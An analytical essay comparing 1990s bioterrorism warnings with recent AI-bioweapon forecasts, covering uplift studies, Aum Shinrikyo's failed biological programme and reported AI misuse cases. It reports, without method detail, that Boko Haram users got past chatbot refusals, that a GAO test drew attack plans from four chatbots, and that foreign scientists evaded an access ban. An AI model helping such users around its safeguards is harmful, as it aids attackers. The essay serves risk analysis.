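# Bioterrorism Alarms of the 1990s and AI Bioweapon Forecasts: The Reasoning They Share

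## What were the bioterrorism alarms of the 1990s, and which AI warnings are compared with them?

Bioterrorism is the deliberate use of disease-causing organisms or toxins (poisons made by living things) by people outside government to harm or frighten a population for political or religious ends. The earlier alarms ran from 1995 to the mid-2000s, when American officials, scientists and security experts warned that terrorists would soon kill thousands or even millions of people with disease, but no attack on that scale came. In the AI-bio warnings, which began in 2023, AI companies, researchers and officials say that artificial intelligence raises the risk of deliberate biological attack, mainly by making expert knowledge available to people who lack it. Sceptics see a resemblance to the earlier alarms and, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) reports, point to the absence of major biological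 attacks in recent decades "despite chronic warnings".

### The earlier alarms

The alarms began with a chemical attack in March 1995, when members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 12 people and sickened about a thousand, according to *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a history of the Clinton administration's policy. Investigators then learned that the cult had also tried and failed to attack with anthrax. American officials who already feared biological terrorism took the news as confirmation. At a meeting of some 400 officials that July, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said that terrorists had crossed a threshold with the Tokyo attack. William Patrick, who had helped lead the American biological weapons programme before President Nixon ended it in 1969, told the same audience that the question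 was no longer whether terrorists would use such weapons but when and where. Senate staff repeated this claim in a report in March 1996.

Iraq, which had admitted in 1995 to a past biological weapons programme, kept the subject in the news. On 16 November 1997, during a dispute over United Nations inspections there, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on the ABC programme *This Week*. He said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

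In the same month, the *New Yorker* writer Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a novel in which a mad scientist infects New York with an engineered virus. President Clinton read it on the advice of Craig Venter, a leading figure in gene sequencing, who had told him that terrorists might be able to combine smallpox with another virus. Clinton urged officials to read the book and asked for their opinion. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the plot was "theoretically plausible". In April 1998, according to a passage by the scholar Martha Crenshaw quoted in Time, the president called scientists and Cabinet members together to discuss the threat. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) objected that a work of fiction had helped to inspire national policy. Through the novel, Clinton was also in part hearing the same experts again. Patrick had quietly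 advised Preston, as Wright records, and Richard Danzig, a member of the administration who had been warning of biological attack since 1995, had helped Preston gain access to people in government.

The Soviet programme became public news in February 1998, when Ken Alibek told ABC that the Soviet weapons could have killed the whole population of the Earth several times over. Alibek had been deputy director of the network of laboratories that hid much of the programme. He defected in 1992 and spent about six years out of public view while the CIA questioned him. On the same broadcast David Franz, a senior scientist in the American biological defence programme, said the likelihood of an attack somewhere in the United States was "fairly high, probably in the next five years". Alibek's disclosures concerned a state with huge facilities, but the broadcast then turned to terrorists, and the interviewees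 said it would be easy for them to produce such weapons.

Late in 1998 Ashton Carter, John Deutch and Philip Zelikow published "Catastrophic Terrorism" in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Carter had been an assistant secretary of defense and Deutch had directed the CIA, so the alarm was not confined to novelists and television. A critic in The New York Review of Books thought the article dramatised the threat much more than Cohen had. Cohen dramatised it too when, in a newspaper article of July 1999, he imagined hospitals as "warehouses for the dead and dying". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) quotes and criticises Cohen's article.

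Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. Arms Control Today's *Anthrax Continues to Surface; Source Unknown* reported an official count of 23 confirmed or suspected cases while the sender was still unknown. The journalist Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, that the letters seemed to President Bush and his advisers to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. In February 2004 Bush was still warning that small groups of fanatics with a single vial of a biological agent could threaten great nations. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher on biological weapons with access to high-security laboratories, had sent the letters alone. If so, the attacker was a government specialist,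 unlike the cults, foreign networks and amateurs in basements that the earlier alarms had warned about.

### The AI-bio warnings

The newer warnings concern two kinds of AI system. Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, learn from text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They pick up biology along with everything else in that text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or propose sequences or structures. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins, and a Stanford biologist has used a model called Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria. The usual worry about language models is that they could guide a beginner through known methods, while the worry about design tools is more that a capable scientist could use them to make something new.

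The danger from either tool depends on uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's performance compared with the same person using other sources. A chatbot that accurately repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one way to measure uplift. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic concedes that a written plan is an imperfect proxy because it leaves out access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully get from written instructions.

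The AI warnings reached the White House as early as the spring of 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a briefing in the office building next to the West Wing. His firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing language models at Anthropic's request, and the tubes held ingredients for a pathogen that a chatbot had helped choose.

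In 2025, concern about biological weapons triggered an AI company's safeguards for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. The company described the step as a precaution and placed the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

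Company leaders spoke more bluntly in 2026. In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biologist by training, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". In June, according to CTC Sentinel, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), published between those statements, drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. Dozens of experts told its reporters that AI was one of several advances that had meaningfully raised the risk, though the newspaper reported that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely. The companies replied that the conversations lacked the detail needed to cause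 harm.

Bergen called the record after 2001 a history of hype, but he takes the new AI warnings more seriously because they come from the industry's leaders rather than politicians. This is a weak reason to treat the two periods differently, since Lederberg, Patrick and Alibek weren't politicians either, and they knew the biology at least as well as any AI executive does. Technical expertise lends weight to claims about what a technology can do, but much less to forecasts of what terrorists will do with it.

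### The sugar bag and the test tubes

In 1997, Cohen showed viewers a bag of sugar to illustrate how little anthrax could devastate a city. His immediate purpose was only to prepare the public for the news that American troops would be vaccinated in case Iraq used anthrax against them. According to Wright, he left out factors such as the effect of weather on living agents and the difficulty of acquiring, producing, preparing and spreading them. She adds that he wildly overestimated the deaths, even under conditions that favoured the attacker. The bag of sugar can convey that a dangerous quantity of anthrax may be small, but it is no evidence that anyone could make that quantity or spread it over a city.

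Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande's box as a black container slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, with a dozen tubes whose contents could cause a pandemic "if assembled correctly". According to a longer passage of the Bloomberg report, reproduced in Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), Claude had suggested the pathogen and given tips on buying the materials. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then bought the synthetic DNA, which is not infectious without skilled laboratory work. The New York Times reports that Esvelt had asked ChatGPT, not Claude, and that a colleague carried the box. In both accounts, the pieces remained unassembled.

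Casagrande's tubes showed that a chatbot could name a candidate pathogen and suggest where to get the parts, and that a buyer could then obtain them without much trouble. But the buyer was an established scientist, so the purchase doesn't show what a stranger could have ordered. Nobody tried to turn the parts into a working pathogen, and nobody checked whether someone using a library would have come up with the same list. Esvelt had bought this DNA specifically to match a dangerous organism, and the ease of the purchase is a fair reason to worry about how companies sell it, with or without chatbots. Chemjobber, a chemistry blogger, therefore went too far in scoffing that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant.

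Months after the briefing, Casagrande was more careful than he had been with his prop. He told a Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) that his team had asked the models several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. He called it a "major shortcoming" that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish whether the models helped more than conventional sources did.

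Later accounts exaggerated both stories. Salon (2000) said Cohen had shown the sugar on a different programme, *Meet the Press*, and that the anthrax would kill everybody in Washington. Hiebert wrote in 2025, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, that Casagrande's stunt "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. A RAND commentary of February 2026 treated the tubes as a message about how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons. The dozen tubes held unassembled parts, so they don't support either claim.

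The props also concern opposite ends of an attack. Cohen assumed a finished weapon and focused on the deaths, while Casagrande took the deaths for granted and showed an early step in getting the weapon. Neither prop had any bearing on the work in between, which is producing a working weapon, or on who would want to try.

### Possible, easier, likely

A warning about bioterrorism may mean that an attack is possible, that attacks are getting easier, or that an attack is likely. People in both periods have shifted from one claim to another, although each needs a different kind of evidence.

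An attack is possible if nothing in biology or engineering rules it out. Hamre's verdict on *The Cobra Event* was that its plot was possible in this sense, and Clinton could not tell from that how probable it was.

The claim that attacks are getting easier requires a comparison between two dates or between people with and without a tool. In Frontline's *William S. Cohen*, an interview from his time in office, the defense secretary said that more countries were bound to develop chemical and biological weapons as information spread on the internet. Anthropic similarly argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits make attacks easier, and that AI lowers the remaining barriers to know-how. Even if either trend is real, an attack may still be too difficult for nearly everyone.

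The likelihood of an attack depends on who the attackers are, what they want and what other weapons are available to them, and a forecast of it must specify a period of time. "Not if but when" specifies none, so it commits the speaker to very little, however bold it sounds. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent every year, an attack would almost certainly come eventually, yet the chance of one in any given decade would be about 10 percent. Franz did name a period, and strictly speaking he was right, since the anthrax letters arrived within his five years. But the letters killed five people, and he had made his forecast on a programme about weapons that could kill millions. A forecast that leaves out the size of the attack can come true without the danger it was meant to describe. Roberts (2003) made a related point in *Bioterrorism*, insisting on a "huge" difference between using such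 weapons and exploiting their full lethal potential.

The AI-bio warnings are often more guarded than the earlier alarms about whether an attack will happen. Anthropic's phrase is "low-probability", while Patrick's was "when and where". Even so, when Bergen writes that terrorists "will likely be able to create pathogens", a hasty reader will take "likely" to describe an attack rather than an ability. Bergen also notes that terrorists tend to stay with guns and vehicles because these are easy to use.

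Sprinzak (1998), in *The Great Superterrorism Scare*, drew the same distinction during the earlier alarms. He granted that a limited number of terrorists might manage to produce and spread chemical or biological agents, but denied that this made a catastrophic attack likely. AI has reopened the argument about whether what a model can explain shows what a person can build with its help, and whether what a person can build shows what anyone will attempt. People disagree about whether today's warnings rely on the inferences that failed in the 1990s, and whether AI has made those inferences sounder.

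## Should a threat estimate start from vulnerability or from the attacker's intent?

David Siegrist of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies wrote in *The Threat of Biological Attack* (1999) that a biological attack requires a vulnerable target and someone with both the capability and the intent to attack it. An estimate of the threat needs to cover all three, but evidence of intent is much harder to get. Officials can count hospital beds and scientists can test what a person or a machine is able to do, but attackers don't publish their plans. People warning about bioterrorism in the 1990s, and more recently about AI bioweapons, have tended to start with whatever they could examine.

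### Siegrist's case for vulnerability

Siegrist wanted the United States to reduce its vulnerability first. He thought the government was already doing much of what it could about attackers' capability and intent, while the country remained unprepared for an attack. It had no sensors to detect a release. Many of the most important protective drugs had short shelf lives. Some local emergency services classed anything above a dozen casualties as a mass-casualty event. The national disaster medical system could call on roughly 100,000 hospital beds, but not all of them had the breathing equipment patients might need. No locality had yet earned the Justice Department's top rating for readiness.

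He also argued that better medicines and emergency care would help against natural outbreaks, which he could predict with more confidence than attacks. About 30 new or returning infectious diseases had appeared in roughly 30 years. This is the soundest part of his case, because spending on medicines and care would do some good even if no terrorist ever tried to use disease.

He wrote briefly and tentatively about intent. He suggested that a hostile state might attack in secret, and that some terrorists now wanted to kill as many people as possible instead of using measured violence to influence an audience. He concluded that intent was "difficult to manage" and that reducing vulnerability was therefore the most promising course. This is reasonable advice on where to put effort, since a government can buy medicine more easily than it can change the minds of people it hasn't identified. A government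 can sensibly follow it without knowing how many people want to attack, but it can't estimate that number from its own vulnerability or from the difficulty of managing intent.

Siegrist also claimed more about capability than his evidence supported. He concluded that the vulnerability and capability required for bioterrorism were both "in place", although the capability he had established belonged mainly to states. Earlier in the article he had written that most nations could make biological weapons, but that terrorist groups might or might not be able to make ones with a broad impact, and that novices could not make reliable weapons by following a recipe.

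### The modelled attack on Providence

In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the risk of a large-scale biological attack was significant. He illustrated "the current biological threat environment" by describing what an attack might do to a city like Providence, Rhode Island. Milton Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, objected that this was a "classic vulnerability assessment" that was not based on a specific, validated threat. Such an assessment takes the attacker, the weapon and the release as given and calculates the damage, so its estimate of deaths in Providence would be the same whether ten groups were planning an attack or none were.

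Runge did consider attackers, saying that terrorists had sought biological agents and that the capability was within their reach. The first claim was true of al-Qaeda, which had tried to obtain anthrax between 1997 and 2001. Leitenberg disputed the second claim and objected to treating an old effort as a current one. He wrote that international terrorist groups had little or no scientific competence and no known access to dangerous strains. A national commission on weapons of mass destruction accepted in December 2008 that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary". Leitenberg also found no public sign that al-Qaeda had resumed its work after December 2001, or that any other international terrorist group had begun such work.

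He also doubted the damage estimates. Even when an attacker is real, nobody can know in advance how devastating an attack will be. The Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters both caused only a small fraction of the casualties they might have.

American assessments of foreign governments relied on similar reasoning. Officials had said that four countries had offensive biological weapons programmes in 1972, and their count rose to thirteen by July 2001 before falling to about six in 2008. In January 2007, Michael Maples, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, referred explicitly to an offensive programme only for Iran and Syria. He said that China, North Korea, India and Pakistan had industries or infrastructure that could support work on biological weapons. Leitenberg pointed out that the same was true of the United States and nearly every country in Europe. Because nearly every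 industrial country has this capability, an intelligence agency can't use it to identify which of them are making weapons.

### The dispute over the Homeland Security model

The department's first *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, completed in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents. For each one, analysts multiplied the likelihood of an attack by the expected consequences, across more than a million combinations of variables. They used intelligence reports and expert judgement to estimate the likelihood that an adversary would acquire, produce and spread the agent. They gave extra weight to the scenarios with the worst consequences.

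The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (January 2008) called this a significant computational advance, but said it still relied on vulnerabilities, severe consequences and capabilities, and gave little consideration to what was known about real adversaries. The model might help officials decide how to respond to an attack, but it did not indicate how worried they should be about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or with ordinary infectious disease. The Center cited the director of the government's National Counterproliferation Center, who had told Congress in 2006 that the key questions for intelligence agencies were not mainly technical. He warned that looking at technology alone could lead people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality".

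The department's model did contain a figure for likelihood, but the dispute is about where that figure came from. Leitenberg suspected that the intelligence agencies had almost nothing to contribute, because few if any terrorist groups were working on biological weapons and those that expressed an interest almost never mentioned a particular pathogen. If he was right, the figure rested mainly on expert opinion, and running those opinions through a computer a million ways could not turn them into evidence about terrorists. He was inferring this, and he is not fully independent of the Center, since he took his description of the model from Alan Pearson, who directed the Center's work on biological and chemical weapons.

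A committee of the National Academy of Sciences also criticised the model in September 2008. According to Leitenberg, the committee wanted the department to represent an intelligent adversary who adapts to defences. He thought this would take the model even further from reality, because no terrorist organisation had yet mastered the most elementary microbiology. Imagining such an adversary is useful for finding holes in a defence, but Leitenberg's objection applies when officials treat that adversary as a description of real people.

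The Center's mixed verdict makes sense given how the risk is calculated. The yearly risk from any one agent is the total number of attempted attacks a year, multiplied by the share of attempts that use that agent, the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. The total number of attempts is the same for every agent on the list, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But it does matter when officials compare bioterrorism with influenza or truck bombs, because the estimated risk from bioterrorism is a hundred times higher with one attempt a year than with one a century.

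### Hidden and changing intent

The usual reply to such criticism is that intent is a poor basis for an estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation conceded that an emphasis on capabilities was understandable and to some extent necessary, because intelligence about adversaries was so scarce. Events around 2001 support this reply. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), al-Qaeda had been trying to produce biological agents for several years, but this was discovered only after American forces had overrun much of Afghanistan. An analyst who relied on known intent before 11 September would have underestimated the intent of the terrorist group that mattered most.

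Bruce Ivins, the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was even harder to foresee. He had worked at the same military laboratory for 27 years, about 20 of them with anthrax, and the FBI did not announce its conclusion until August 2008. Analysts watching foreign terrorist groups would have had no reason to look at him.

An attacker's intent can also change faster than a country can build defences. Al-Qaeda began its biological effort in 1997 or 1998, so an accurate estimate from 1996 would have been out of date within two years. A country that waited for proof of intent before developing a vaccine or expanding its hospitals might well start too late.

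These are good reasons to distrust a low estimate of intent, but not to replace it with an estimate of vulnerability. Al-Qaeda's hidden project failed without ever obtaining a dangerous strain, and Leitenberg calls the group's work "incompetent in the extreme". Anyone who had learned of the project and assumed its members were competent would have overestimated the danger. The work apparently ended in 2001, which suggests that an estimate of intent can become too high over time as well as too low. The Ivins case drew attention to trained insiders with access to strains, and a model of an attack on Providence would not have revealed them either. When intent is uncertain, it is sensible to use a range for the number of attempts, from very few to many. A warning based on vulnerability alone omits that number, so its audience may assume the highest one.

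### Where AI evaluations fall

Intelligence agencies judge terrorists' interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mainly by intent and capability, according to the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024). AI companies' evaluations measure part of capability by testing what a model can do or how much it can help a person. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of the help the model might be able to give, without needing evidence that any terrorist had asked for it.

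Government testers have worked in the same way. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Antonia Juelich, 2026) describes a test that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. The result is a serious criticism of the companies' safeguards, but because federal investigators wrote the prompts, it doesn't show how many terrorists are making similar requests.

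The companies chose their starting point for much the same reason as Siegrist. Anthropic can change what Claude will answer but not who wants to kill people, so it can defend a safeguard without forecasting an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations provide evidence of a capability but cannot show that anyone would ever use it to develop biological weapons.

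AI companies can see some of what people ask their models to do, which is evidence nobody had in the 1990s. Researchers can also ask former terrorists how they used the models. Both kinds of evidence appeared in 2026.

### The Boko Haram interviews

Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, spoke to 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her findings in detail. Former members of both main factions told her that their commanders had used chatbots to identify captured military equipment, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Both factions had set up special AI units, and foreign jihadists had come to train selected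 commanders. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users could often get an answer another way.

One former fighter said that the group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack, and had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes another case, in which one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

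All of this concerns conventional weapons. Juelich reported no biological work, although some former members told her that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them. She treats this as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism scholar at Leiden University, says he thinks AI is more likely to make groups better at what they already do than to produce new types of attack or new weapons.

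The interviews are strong evidence that jihadists use AI for more than propaganda. The evidence on biological intent is mixed. Some members had no objection in principle to killing on a huge scale, but their leaders, who had chatbots, paid subscriptions and outside training, used them for guns, bombs and raids. Habit may not be the only reason, because AI that helps a group with biology also helps it with explosives. Even if a biological attack becomes easier, conventional attacks become more attractive too.

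The evidence has gaps. Yakubu Mohammed (2026) notes in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the study relies primarily on the interviews. It therefore records what former members remember and believe, which may differ from what the chatbots told them. According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who would probably have known about most weapons work. But ADF Magazine, which covers African security, dates their last involvement to 2024, before the release of today's stronger models. Leaders kept ordinary fighters away from the chatbots and could also have hidden a biological project from the interviewees. And Boko Haram holds territory and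 fights an army, so its choices are a poor basis for predicting those of a lone attacker or an apocalyptic cult.

### Anthropic's five cases

The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involve very different people. All were scientists, and they or the services they used had got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins.

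In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a virus that might cause a pandemic. The filters restricted this person to Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help. In the third, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how viruses evade the immune system, with an explicit focus on weakening a virus. The fourth case was a toxin project whose stated goal was to develop new medicines, including painkillers. In the fifth, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe them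 vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic says it is not asserting that these scientists intended harm. It takes the cases as evidence that state institutions of concern are pursuing research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and are going to some trouble to use Claude for it, but not as evidence that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent. The national security publication War on the Rocks described them as five cases of users who wanted "help enhancing pathogens or toxins". That is a stronger claim than Anthropic made, and it does not describe the third and fourth cases well.

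The concealment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. The vague progress reports and the military institute are more suspicious, though defensive research under a secretive government might involve both. Anthropic adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

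Anthropic also observes that people who state a malicious purpose openly are often not very sophisticated, while skilled ones can make their requests look harmless. A company that estimated intent by counting the users who say they want to kill people would therefore include many who could never build a weapon and miss the few who could. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this problem, though better monitoring may reduce it.

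Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is closer to a rate than the five cases the company picked for being notable. But it counts research projects at government-linked laboratories, not attempted attacks, and it excludes the beginners and small groups who feature in most AI-bio warnings. Because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, outsiders can't easily check which projects deserved suspicion.

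### The number of attempts

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the missing number. Suppose 1 in 100 attempts at a biological attack succeeds, and help from AI raises this to 3 in 100. For small numbers, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by each attempt's chance of success.

| Attempts | Yearly risk without AI help | Yearly risk with AI help | Risk over ten years without AI help | Risk over ten years with AI help |
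|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| One a year | 1% | 3% | about 10% | about 26% |

AI triples the yearly risk in both rows. In the first row, this adds 0.2 percentage points a year, or one more successful attack every 500 years on average. In the second, it adds 2 points, or one more every 50 years. A minister told only that AI had tripled the risk would not know which row described the country, and so how urgently to act. An uplift trial can at best provide the ratio, and neither Juelich's interviews nor Anthropic's cases provide the number of attempts.

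The example also assumes that AI leaves this number unchanged, which may be wrong. If easier access to expertise encouraged twice as many people to try, the risk would rise sixfold instead of threefold. If better bombs and better-planned raids drew half of the would-be attackers away from biology, the risk would rise by only half. The same uplift trial result would be consistent with both outcomes.

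Siegrist's advice holds up better than the threat estimates that officials built on similar reasoning. A medicine that halved the deaths from a successful attack would halve the expected deaths in either row, so he could recommend it without knowing how often anyone would attempt an attack. But he would have needed an estimate of the number of attempts to decide how much the medicine was worth, or whether a government would save more lives by spending the money on influenza.

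## What does the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme show?

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also spent years trying to kill with biological weapons. It had the most extensive such programme yet discovered outside a government, but every attempt failed. Because the cult clearly wanted to kill on a large scale, the case is evidence about how likely a determined group is to succeed. People have drawn opposite lessons from it since 1995.

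Much of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study based on interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. Its lead author, Richard Danzig, was one of the officials behind the earlier alarms. Apparently nobody had questioned these members closely about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The political scientist Philipp Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the study, assessed its findings soon afterwards in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the main source for the history that follows.

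### A rich cult with an apocalyptic plan

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist and masseur, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara predicted an apocalypse. At first he taught that he and his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

The violence also grew gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. In 1989 members killed the follower's best friend when he tried to leave the cult, and later that year they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek traces the turn towards mass killing to the 1990 parliamentary election, when the cult spent millions of dollars on its candidates and won hardly any votes.

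By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. US Senate staff estimated its resources at more than $1 billion, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Bleek's account, gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion. Aum spent some of the money on far-fetched projects. It bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium, and several members visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about machines that could cause earthquakes. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for.

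### The attacks that harmed nobody

Asahara once asked his disciples to name the most potent poison, and one of them answered botulinum, a bacterial toxin that causes paralysis. After the election he ordered the cult to acquire it. Members avoided the collections that supply bacteria to laboratories, presumably because an order could have led the police to them. Using crude homemade equipment, they produced a yellow liquid, which Danzig's team estimated at 450 metric tons. Bleek is wary of this figure, which rests on members' memories and implies enough liquid to fill dozens of large trucks.

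The cult had good reason to suspect that the liquid was harmless. Mice injected with it showed no clear toxic effect, though a few died of unknown causes. One member reportedly slipped into a tank and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. The cult still sprayed the liquid from trucks in 1990, near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. It made nobody ill, and the police did not notice the spraying.

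That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Their colleagues expected a raid, so they dismantled the weapons plants. The cult resumed work in 1992, this time on anthrax, apparently only because Asahara wanted it.

In July 1993, cult members sprayed a liquid from the roof of one of their buildings in Kameido, a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around them. Some birds and pets apparently died, though nobody established the cause. The police took samples, but no laboratory tested them until after the sarin attack nearly two years later. The cult later sprayed from a truck, altered its preparation and tried again in Tokyo. It also returned to botulinum that year, using small amounts against individuals and a subway station, again without harming anyone.

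The geneticist Paul Keim and his colleagues later examined a sample from the 1993 release and identified a vaccine strain, a form of the anthrax bacterium too weak to cause the disease. When Danzig's team asked Keim to re-examine the strain in 2010, he found that it closely matched one held at the university where Seiichi Endo, the head of the cult's biological programme, had been an undergraduate.

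Writers still disagree about how a group bent on mass murder came to release a vaccine strain. The usual explanation is bungling, perhaps a clerical error in an order. Others have proposed that the release was a rehearsal, or that someone inside the cult sabotaged the work. Danzig and colleagues suggested that a contact at Endo's old university had supplied the strain, and that the cult knew what it was. Two important members told them that the cult had planned to make it lethal by "genetic engineering". Bleek finds this explanation plausible but speculative, and thinks the engineering was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. Endo, the person most likely to know, declined to be interviewed.

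### Why the sarin attack is separate evidence

Aum developed chemical weapons alongside the biological ones and eventually in place of them. It killed or injured people with sarin several times, most notoriously in the Tokyo subway. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig on why the two programmes had different results. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe".

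Many accounts don't separate Aum's chemical programme from its biological one. The published abstract of Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, concludes that groups outside government are capable of making "chemical and biological agents". Aum's record supports this only for chemical agents. The abstract also calls the subway attack the first use of such a weapon by a non-state group, although Aum had used sarin before. More recently, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* used Aum's sarin to illustrate what could go wrong with AI and biology. The sarin shows that a cult with enough money and a willingness to kill can make a technically demanding weapon, but not how hard a biological weapon would have been to make.

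Aum's chemical and biological programmes amount to a rough experiment because they had the same leader, money and need for secrecy. The chemical programme killed people, but the biological programme never made anyone ill. Whatever was wrong with Aum as an organisation did not stop it from making a nerve agent, and any explanation of the biological failure that relies only on bad management has to account for that.

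### What went wrong

Endo was less qualified than he appeared. He had studied veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate in virology, but the cult worked mainly with bacteria and their toxins. According to Bleek, he was not a microbiologist and lacked tacit knowledge of how to handle bacteria. Another senior member's medical training did not fill this gap.

Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich returned to these weaknesses in War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026, drawing on interviews by Danzig's team. Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026) summarised their article for Russian readers in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"). Marshall and Juelich argue that making a biological weapon takes several kinds of scientist and engineer, and that no single person is likely to have all the skills. Endo gave important tasks to members with no biological training, and people who were not engineers improvised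 the equipment.

Secrecy kept knowledge from the people who needed it. The hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who did not understand them, and members competing with one another gained by having something ready to use, whether or not anyone had checked that it worked. Haste made these problems worse. When the cult considered buying a commercial sprayer, it learned that delivery would take about two months, and Asahara ordered his followers to build one instead. His doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, remembered that the homemade machine spouted like a whale and kept breaking down.

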